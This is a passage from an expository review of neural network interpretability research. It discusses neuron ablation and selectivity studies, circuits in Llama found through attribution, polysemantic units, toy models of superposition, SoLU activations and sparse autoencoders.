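The gap between 0.61 and the earlier average of 0.151 overstates the progress. The two studies examined different models on different text, and Choi's team scored descriptions on the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations and only five random ones. Their simulator had also been trained on descriptions similar to those it was used to score. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the averages dropped to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert. The machine still scored higher, but it had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert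 averaged three. The team lists the reliance on top excerpts and possible quirks of the simulator as limitations, and mentions neurons labelled as biblical that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first of these limitations. It argues that evaluations with human raters are also unreliable, because they usually show people only the inputs with the highest activations, and it introduces a cheaper way of collecting ratings that also covers inputs with lower activations. However, according to the supplement, the comparison covers a few models and layers, mostly late layers of image classifiers. The study supports the general criticism, but its ranking of description methods may not hold for neurons in language models.

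A single description will fail if a neuron responds to several different things, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows several descriptions per neuron. One language model lists every pattern it finds in the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, and a second splits this list into single conditions. A clustering program groups the conditions that mean roughly the same thing. For each group, another model then proposes a description, tests how well it predicts the neuron's activations, and revises it, usually for about five rounds.

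In the layers tested, the method found between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The revisions raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.334 to 0.390 in one layer of Llama and from 0.517 to 0.619 in one layer of Gemma. This shows that feedback from the neuron itself improves a description. The main comparison is with the same method without revisions, so it doesn't show how much the splitting helps.

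The number of meanings is less certain. The clustering program groups descriptions by similarity, so the count depends partly on how finely the first model splits its observations and on how similar descriptions must be to share a group. Two conditions that seem unrelated can also have a common cause. For example, a neuron that responds only to the word "bank" would respond to both of its uses. A model given only "stab" and "НАБ" might count two meanings and miss the shared letters.

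## Does a selective unit matter to what the network does?

A language model can contain a neuron that responds only to French text and still handle French just as well without it. Later layers may not use what the neuron adds to the residual stream, or many other neurons may add much the same thing. Even an accurate description of what activates a unit doesn't show whether the network would behave differently without it. Researchers test this by changing the unit's activation while the network is running and measuring how the output changes.

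### Switching units off and on

Ablation fixes a unit's activation at a constant value, usually zero or its average over a dataset, and leaves the rest of the network alone. It is the counterpart of a lesion in neuroscience. If ablating a bed-selective unit makes the network worse at recognising beds, the network was probably using that unit to recognise them. The opposite test forces a unit to a high value on inputs that would not normally activate it, though both tests can give misleading results.

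One problem is redundancy. Suppose a network labels a scene as snowy if the activations of two snow units add up to more than 1, and each unit has an activation of 2 whenever there is snow. Removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both makes the network miss all snow. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a trained classifier withstood damage partly because different units represented the same features. Some of its units mattered to most classes, some to only a few, and some to none.

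Later layers can also compensate for a missing unit. Suppose a unit has activation a, a unit in the next layer computes max(0, 5 − a), and the output is the sum of the two. When a is 5, the output is 5 + 0. Ablating the first unit by setting a to 0 makes it 0 + 5, so removing the unit that had supplied the whole output doesn't change the output. In CLIP, replacing the activations of a layer of units with their averages did much more harm when later layers could not adjust.

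Redundancy and compensation hide a unit's importance, whereas setting the unit to an unnatural value can exaggerate it. If a unit's activation always lies between 6 and 10, later layers never received a zero from it in training, so the damage from setting it to zero may come from the unusual value rather than from the missing information. Using the unit's average isn't always safer, because the average can also be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is at 0 on nine images out of ten and at 10 on the tenth has an average of 1. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because the networks' activation function turns negative sums into zero, which makes zero an ordinary value. Forcing a unit to a high value carries the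 same risk, and it shows what the unit can do rather than what it normally does.

### Do networks depend more on their selective units?

Morcos and colleagues first tested whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on individual units than networks that learn general patterns. To force a network to memorise, they shuffled some of the training labels, so that a picture of a horse might have the label "ship". They then ablated more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner. This was true of a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use.

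The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. The team trained 200 networks of the same design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

If good networks depend less on any one unit, their highly selective units may not be especially important. Morcos and colleagues tested this by comparing each unit's class selectivity index with how much the network's error rose when they ablated the unit. The correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where ablating more selective units tended to increase error less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. The team warned that studying highly selective units, or synthesising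 their preferred inputs, might mislead researchers about how a network works.

They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This is an important limitation because a curve detector, for example, responds to clocks, cups and wheels, so its class selectivity would be low even if the network relied on it heavily.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They examined a unit that responds to beds in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The average changed little because a 23-point loss on one class in 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered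 accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

That last figure uses the worst result out of 365 classes for each unit. With 200 test images per class, some class is likely to lose a few points after almost any change to the network. The team therefore repeated the test after randomly rotating the layer, removing one random direction at a time instead of one unit. The worst-hit classes lost less this way, so the damage from removing units isn't just a result of picking the worst class.

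Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class. They trained a simple classifier to predict which class removing a unit would hurt most, based on the unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38 per cent of the units in two networks it had not seen before, compared with about one in 365 for random guessing.

The two studies largely agree on the data. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, and that removing selective units does, if anything, less overall damage. This is to be expected, because a unit that helps with only three of 365 classes can't change the average much, unlike one that helps a little with all of them. Average accuracy will therefore almost always make selective units look unimportant, so it is a poor test of whether the network uses them for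 the things they respond to.

### Removing and adding objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined ablation with the labels from Network Dissection. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another network trained on the 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the units by the damage that removing each one did on the training images. They then removed whole groups of units and tested the network on new images. These are the results for ski resorts:

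| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance: 50%) | Choosing among all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6 points.

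Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their labels. The table therefore shows that each class depends on a few units, but not that those units generally respond to something a person could name. A separate comparison gives some evidence that they do, since units among the top four for many classes also tended to match a concept more closely. This may help explain the result of Morcos and colleagues. A tree unit presumably helps the network recognise parks and orchards as well as ski resorts, so it can be selective for an object without being selective for any class.

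Bau and colleagues also studied generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The generator's units are active before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" may help to draw trees but can't be detecting them. In a generator trained on photographs of churches, the team compared the units' activations with the objects in the finished pictures. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must help to draw trees.

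The team tried to add a door by forcing 20 door units to high activations at a chosen place in the picture. A door usually appeared if the place was on a building, especially where there was already a window. The door's size and style suited the building. A door almost never appeared in the sky or on a tree. The same units at the same activations produced different doors, or none, depending on what the rest of the network was generating. "Door unit" is a reasonable name for them only if it means they make a door more likely where one would fit. The team switched on all 20 units together, so the experiment doesn't show what any one of them does.

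### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it learned to work with. As *Selectivity considered harmful* points out, this can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. An image classifier normally adjusts its weights to reduce its classification error. They had it minimise

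classification error − α × average class selectivity

instead, where the average covers the units in every layer except the output. With a negative α, training pushes selectivity down, and with a positive α it pushes selectivity up.

With ordinary training, a ResNet18 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. When selectivity was reduced to 0.22, accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and it got worse only below roughly 0.10. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

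Even the smallest tested increase in selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy significantly, and the largest reduced it to about 25 per cent.

A network might lower its selectivity index without becoming less selective in a meaningful way. If a unit averages 5 on one class and 0.5 on the others, adding 10 to all its activations lowers the index from 0.82 to 0.18, but the unit still separates the classes just as well. The network could also move its selectivity from single units to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos tested for both possibilities with a comparison unaffected by added constants and rotations, and still found that the less selective networks represented images differently from ordinary ones. They also searched each layer for the most selective weighted combination of units. The selectivity of these combinations generally fell too, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional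 layers.

These results suggest that much of the class selectivity in ordinary image classifiers is an unnecessary by-product of training. This is compatible with the damage that Zhou and colleagues found, because a network that has learned a bed unit may rely on it to recognise bedrooms, even though another network could learn to recognise them equally well without one.

The conclusion may not extend to simpler features or to language. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units strongly selective for edge orientation harmed image classifiers more than removing less selective ones. For language models, they cite conflicting results. In one study, removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others. In another, removing the sentiment neuron discovered by Radford's team had no clear effect.

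### Which neurons does a language model use for grammar?

Researchers often try to explain a language model's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to produce it. Many had come to think single neurons were poor building blocks for circuits, and used directions found by sparse autoencoders instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this view on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

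Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The team looked for the neurons responsible for the gap between the right and wrong verbs' scores.

Ablating Llama's MLP neurons one by one at every token would be very slow. The team instead estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions of a sentence by the gradient, the rate at which the score gap changes with that activation. This estimate can be poor because the gradient changes as the activation does. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations, which in this study took ten backward passes through the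 model.

Arora and colleagues got better results from a method called RelP, which needs only one pass. It replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output on the sentence being analyzed. For example, Llama's activation function is x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying x by the ordinary gradient there, 1.09, gives 2.18, more than the function's whole output. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.88, and 2 × 0.88 gives the correct 1.76. It treats attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream in a similar way, so the contributions in each layer add up to the right total.

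To check a circuit, the team went back to the original model and set every neuron outside the circuit to its average. They scored the result by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit only − gap with no neurons) / (gap in the full model − gap with no neurons).

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average value. If the score for "are" exceeds the score for "is" by 5 points in the full model, 1 point with no neurons, and 4.6 points with the circuit alone, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The team also removed only the circuit and checked that the gap fell to about the level with no neurons. Without this check, they could have missed a second set of neurons that did the same job.

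A circuit of about 200 neurons performed almost perfectly on both tests. The paper's summary gives only the order of magnitude, about 100. Either number is less than 0.05% of the model's neurons. But the attention layers kept running throughout, so these neurons don't produce the agreement by themselves.

With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder directions, but this gap disappeared for MLP layers with RelP. Earlier studies found a much wider gap partly because they wrongly treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's *output* as its neurons. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from hidden units, probably because the coordinates, unlike hidden units, don't each have their own activation function.

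This is good evidence that autoencoders aren't needed to find small circuits, at least for a simple grammatical task. But the team concedes that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger obstacle. When the team started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they had to keep around 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent.

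Most activations also seem to matter little at any given moment, which is consistent with a small circuit. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through another open model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

### Changing the answer with one neuron

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The chat version of Llama has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question. The team chose 23 that had especially meaningful automatic descriptions from Choi and colleagues, and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

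They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant between −4 and 4, which is called steering. Steering every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the change fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. They had selected the 23 neurons by hand and picked a suitable constant for each group, so the example shows only that some of the 257 neurons do what their descriptions suggest.

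A test on a single neuron is more convincing, because the team ran it on all 50 questions in their dataset and kept the constant between 0 and 2. This neuron had the highest contribution in the "say a capital" group. According to its automatic description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of the questions, steering this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

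Networks contain a lot of redundancy, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The capital neuron may be an exception because it seems to help the model take the final step from a state to its capital, rather than store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Without that step, the model gives the state, which it has already worked out.

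If single neurons have predictable effects, they might replace tools that researchers have to train. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this in several open models, choosing neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

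## Why do some units respond to things that seem unrelated?

Unit 4e:55, named after its layer and number, is in a later layer of InceptionV1 and responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. This is the unit whose synthetic images showed cats, foxes and cars in 2017. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described synthetic images with distinct whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and concluded that the unit was not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. They called such units polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to their work.

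*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described a mixed unit, whose synthetic image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub whatever image the optimisation started from. But the paper is mainly about units that respond to different views of related things. A unit for grocery stores, for example, may respond to both the sign outside and the shelves inside.

Language models seem to have more of these units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

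A mixed unit's activation doesn't show which of its subjects is present. If 4e:55 is strongly active, the image may contain a cat, a car or both. Mixed units also make the weights harder to interpret. A later unit for cars might have a positive weight from 4e:55 and a negative weight from a fur unit that cancels the effect when the image shows a cat. Someone who looked only at the first weight could wrongly conclude that the network treats cats as evidence of cars. If two connected units each respond to four subjects, the connection could be there for any of sixteen pairs of subjects, and most of those pairings may be accidental. The analysis of the curve detectors worked because the researchers knew what the earlier units detected.

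### Are single units special at all?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most activated a single unit with the images that scored highest along a random direction in activation space, and found that both sets looked equally meaningful. The paper suggested that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. If so, we should expect units to respond to seemingly unrelated things, and would need to explain why some respond to only one kind of thing.

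In the rotation experiment with AlexNet, however, Zhou and colleagues found that for most concepts the best single unit did better than the best rotated combination. The two results can be reconciled. Similar images tend to lie close together in activation space, so the top few along almost any direction will resemble one another, as happened with BERT's sentences. Judging a handful of top images by eye is therefore a poor way to distinguish units from random directions. Network Dissection's comparison with labelled pixels is a stricter test, and units do better on it, but it doesn't explain why some units respond to seemingly unrelated things.

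### Five features in two dimensions

The most influential explanation is superposition, in which features outnumber units, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks do this when trained on suitable data. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew what the features were.

Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers, h, and then recover it:

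h = Wx,
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying by Wᵀ compares h with each direction. The term b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

With five features and a two-number h, the network kept more features as sparsity increased. When the features were nearly always active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon.

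Suppose each direction in the pentagon has length 1, and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Then h equals the first direction, and comparing it with each direction gives the cosine of the angle between them:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Cosine | After a bias of −0.31 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | −1.12 | 0 |
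| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

Only the right feature is left. Its value of 0.69 is too low, but the network can correct this by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a feature value of 1 comes out as almost exactly 1. A value of 0.5 comes out as about 0.27, so the recovery is approximate.

ReLU is essential here. In a purely linear network, an output of −0.81 for an absent feature is as large an error as +0.81, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active.

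The network can make errors when two features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the comparisons give 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the bias of −0.31 and ReLU, the only positive output is 0.31 for feature 2, which is inactive, and both active features are lost. Neighbouring features don't have this problem, so features 1 and 2 are both recovered correctly when they are active together. When each feature is active half the time, two or more of the five are active on 81 per cent of inputs, but when each is active a tenth of the time, this falls to 8 per cent. Sparsity therefore makes the errors rare enough for the extra features to be worth having.

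Real layers have many more than two dimensions. The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the interference between any two features can be small. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the conditions as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than total features.

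Superposition may also explain why a mixed unit responds to things that seem so unrelated. Overlap does the least harm between features that rarely appear together, such as Korean text and HTTP requests. In the toy networks, features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while those that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones.

### When the units themselves matter

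We can't yet conclude anything about units from the pentagon. Turning all five directions by 10 degrees would change both numbers in h but not the angles between the directions, so the outputs would stay the same. Since no pair of axes is better than any other, it makes little sense to ask whether a coordinate of h is polysemantic. The residual stream of a transformer is similar in this respect.

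Elhage and colleagues therefore put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx). ReLU acts on each unit separately, which means that rotation now matters. It leaves (1, 0) unchanged, but it turns the same vector rotated by 135 degrees, (−0.71, 0.71), into (0, 0.71). With ten features and five units, the best networks arranged themselves as follows:

| How often each feature is active | What the units represent |
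|---|---|
| At least 50% of the time | One feature each |
| About 20 to 50% | Three units have one feature each, and the other two share three features |
| About 5 to 8% | All five units are mixed, and together represent eight features |
| 4% or less | Every feature corresponds to a pair of units |

Five units form exactly ten pairs, enough for each of the ten features to have its own pair. So networks of the same design can have pure units, mixed units or both, depending on how sparse the features are. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each case and showed the best one, so the table describes good solutions rather than typical ones.

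They saw the same shift in a larger network that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. Many of its units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Such a unit's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture of features. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in language models.

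Elhage and colleagues say that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. They also built the crucial conditions, sparse features and too few units, into their setup. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has since reported some direct evidence of crowding in a trained transformer, which has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 numbers. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Since the weight can only do harm, it is probably a by-product of representing so many tokens with so few numbers. This is good evidence of superposition in the residual stream, but much weaker evidence about MLP neurons, where the activation function encourages features to align with single units.

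### Other explanations

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible cause of it. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats superposition as a particularly fundamental cause but notes that there are others.

The simplest alternative is that the layer has enough units for all its features, but the features don't line up with individual units. For example, a layer with 100 units might represent 60 features as directions at right angles to one another, each spread over several units. Some rotation of the layer's activations would then give every feature its own coordinate, which is impossible when there are more features than units.

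Evidence for one of these explanations often fits the other. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* grouped the activations in an early layer of a ResNet-50 into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units on the paper's automatic interpretability index, which the paper presented as support for superposition. But 128 directions scored about as well as 512, so the result doesn't require the layer to have more features than units.

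Units can also become mixed by chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many units as features. The random starting weights can favour the same unit for several features, and training may then leave them together. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 units, about five pairs would share a unit, even though at least 900 units would have no feature. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

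Sometimes a unit responds to unrelated things because this lowers the model's loss. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training would therefore produce a mixed neuron, even though a single neuron can't hold overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

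A layer may also use a compositional code, in which only the combination of units has a clear meaning. Three on-off units can distinguish eight objects, but each unit is then on for four of them, and those four may seem unrelated. The strength of the activations may also carry information. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up the activations in one layer can switch units in later layers on or off. The same direction may then have different effects at different strengths, which makes it doubtful that directions are the basic unit of explanation.

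Finally, the inputs may have something in common that nobody has noticed. For example, a unit that responds to pianos, zebras and pedestrian crossings looks mixed, but it may be responding to black and white stripes. Ait Hou and Hwa found a real case in GPT-2, where shared word forms explained some of the apparent mixing. This explanation is hard to rule out because a researcher who finds no common property may not have thought to try the right concept.

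We can't decide between these explanations just by listing what a neuron responds to. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires evidence that the features' directions overlap and, for the stronger claim, that more features can be recovered from the activations than the layer has dimensions. This is a sensible standard, but to meet it we need a way to count features. Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it doesn't help much with counting the features in the network being studied.

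### An activation function that favours single neurons

If mixed neurons are the problem, one solution is to train models that have fewer of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where x is the list of all the neurons' sums, and softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A pattern concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter in every position. The function therefore penalises features that spread across many neurons.

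To test the effect, three evaluators judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes, without knowing which activation function each model used. They spent a minute or two reading the passages that most activated each neuron, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In the four smaller sizes, about 35 per cent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. In the largest size, with 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent, or about 20 and 25 neurons, a difference that could easily be chance.

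SoLU alone made the models much worse at predicting text, about as bad as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's whole list of activations to a standard size. But LayerNorm can also undo what SoLU does. When a pattern is spread across many neurons and none is strongly active, SoLU shrinks the pattern, then LayerNorm enlarges it again and passes it on.

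One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples from before and after the rescaling. After the rescaling, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with either word. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which set each example came from. Still, it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to see while hiding others in small activations that a researcher would probably ignore.

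Elhage and colleagues found that performance fell when they used an unusual activation function to discourage features spread across many units, and recovered when they added LayerNorm, which allowed such features again. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, because the activation function could have hurt performance for other reasons and LayerNorm often helps training anyway.

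The team later became more pessimistic about their measure too, because a neuron can seem to respond to one thing at its strongest activations and still respond to unrelated things at weaker ones. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore better evidence that neurons became clearer at their strongest activations than that they respond to fewer unrelated things overall.

### Splitting a unit by what drives it

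Another approach leaves the network alone and splits the mixed unit. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, start from the idea that if a unit responds to both dogs and mazes, different earlier units probably drive it in the two cases. For each of the 100 images that most activate unit k, they estimate the contribution of every unit i in the layer below:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ.

Here A is a unit's activation, and the derivative measures how fast unit k's activation changes with unit i's. Suppose unit k has an activation of 6 on two images. A fur unit contributes all 6 in the first image, and a line unit contributes all 6 in the second. The activations are identical, but the contributions fall into separate groups. A clustering program finds these groups, and each becomes a "virtual" neuron. For a new image, the method calculates the contributions and picks the closest group.

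In ResNet image classifiers, the method separated one unit's preferred images into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and wild boar. The team used CLIP to measure how similar the images within each group were. By this measure, the method worked better than clustering the images by the layer's activations, probably because activations also reflect whatever else is in the picture. It did almost as well as grouping the cropped pictures directly with DINOv2.

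No people judged the groups, and the clustering program always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, which was two in the main experiment. Separate groups also don't prove that the subjects are unrelated, since a unit for dogs' heads might draw on different earlier units for heads that face left and heads that face right. PURE splits the unit only in the analysis, and the next layer still receives one number from it. PURE can therefore help explain why the unit was active on a given image, but not how the network distinguishes a dog from a maze.

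### Sparse autoencoders

If features are in superposition, the natural remedy is to look for their directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few learned directions d₁, d₂, …:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,
fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

The coefficient fᵢ shows how active direction i is, and training sets all the other quantities on the right. Training aims to minimise the squared error of the sum plus λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The second term penalises every active direction, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

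The pentagon shows why this might work. If the first feature lies along the first unit, the second feature's direction is (0.31, 0.95). Describing it with the two units takes both numbers, which add up to 1.26. An autoencoder that has learned all five directions needs only one coefficient, equal to 1, so the penalty favours the true features over the units.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer transformer. Its MLP layer has 512 neurons, and the autoencoder they studied most closely has 4,096 directions. One direction responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate this direction. The share rises to 98 per cent at high activations. Removing the direction's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched this direction,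 and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

To compare directions with neurons more generally, one of the researchers rated both without knowing which was which. The ratings covered 412 ranges of activation from 162 directions and neurons, rather than just the top examples. The directions had a median score of 12, where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable. The neurons had a median of 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Anthropic's language model Claude also described the directions better than the neurons. Given these descriptions, it identified which tokens a direction made more likely 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent by chance.

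This was the strongest evidence yet against using the neuron as the unit of explanation, and sparse autoencoders soon became the standard tool. But it came from one rater and one very small model. The reconstruction was also incomplete. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's version preserved 79 per cent of the benefit the model normally gets from the layer. An autoencoder with 131,072 directions raised this to 94.5 per cent, but it used 256 directions for every neuron.

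### Do the directions belong to the model?

An autoencoder might find interpretable directions only because text has many regularities. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling their transformer's weights and training another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its directions responded to a single token, and the team found the rest hard to interpret. They concluded that the richer directions came from what the original model had learned.

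Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream. A language model described each direction, then used that description to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the direction. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with what Bricken's team had found.

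A random network can do this well because rare words are already sparse in its input, and random weights preserve much of that structure. But Heap and colleagues found that most directions in the random networks were active on only one or a few tokens, even in late layers, whereas those in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens with depth. So autoencoders probably do pick up things that a model has learned, but a high average score isn't evidence of it. The same caution applies to vision, where *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* found that directions were more interpretable than units even in untrained networks.

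The directions themselves can also be polysemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces this to features that often occur together. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active with a value of 1. Describing them separately takes two coefficients that add up to 2, while a single direction halfway between them takes one coefficient of 1.41. The penalty that helped to find the pentagon's features therefore favours a mixture here. The paper's theory predicts this for small autoencoders as well, so the effect doesn't depend on having too many directions. It may explain why, when Gorton's autoencoder split the curve unit into three directions, one of them responded to both curves.

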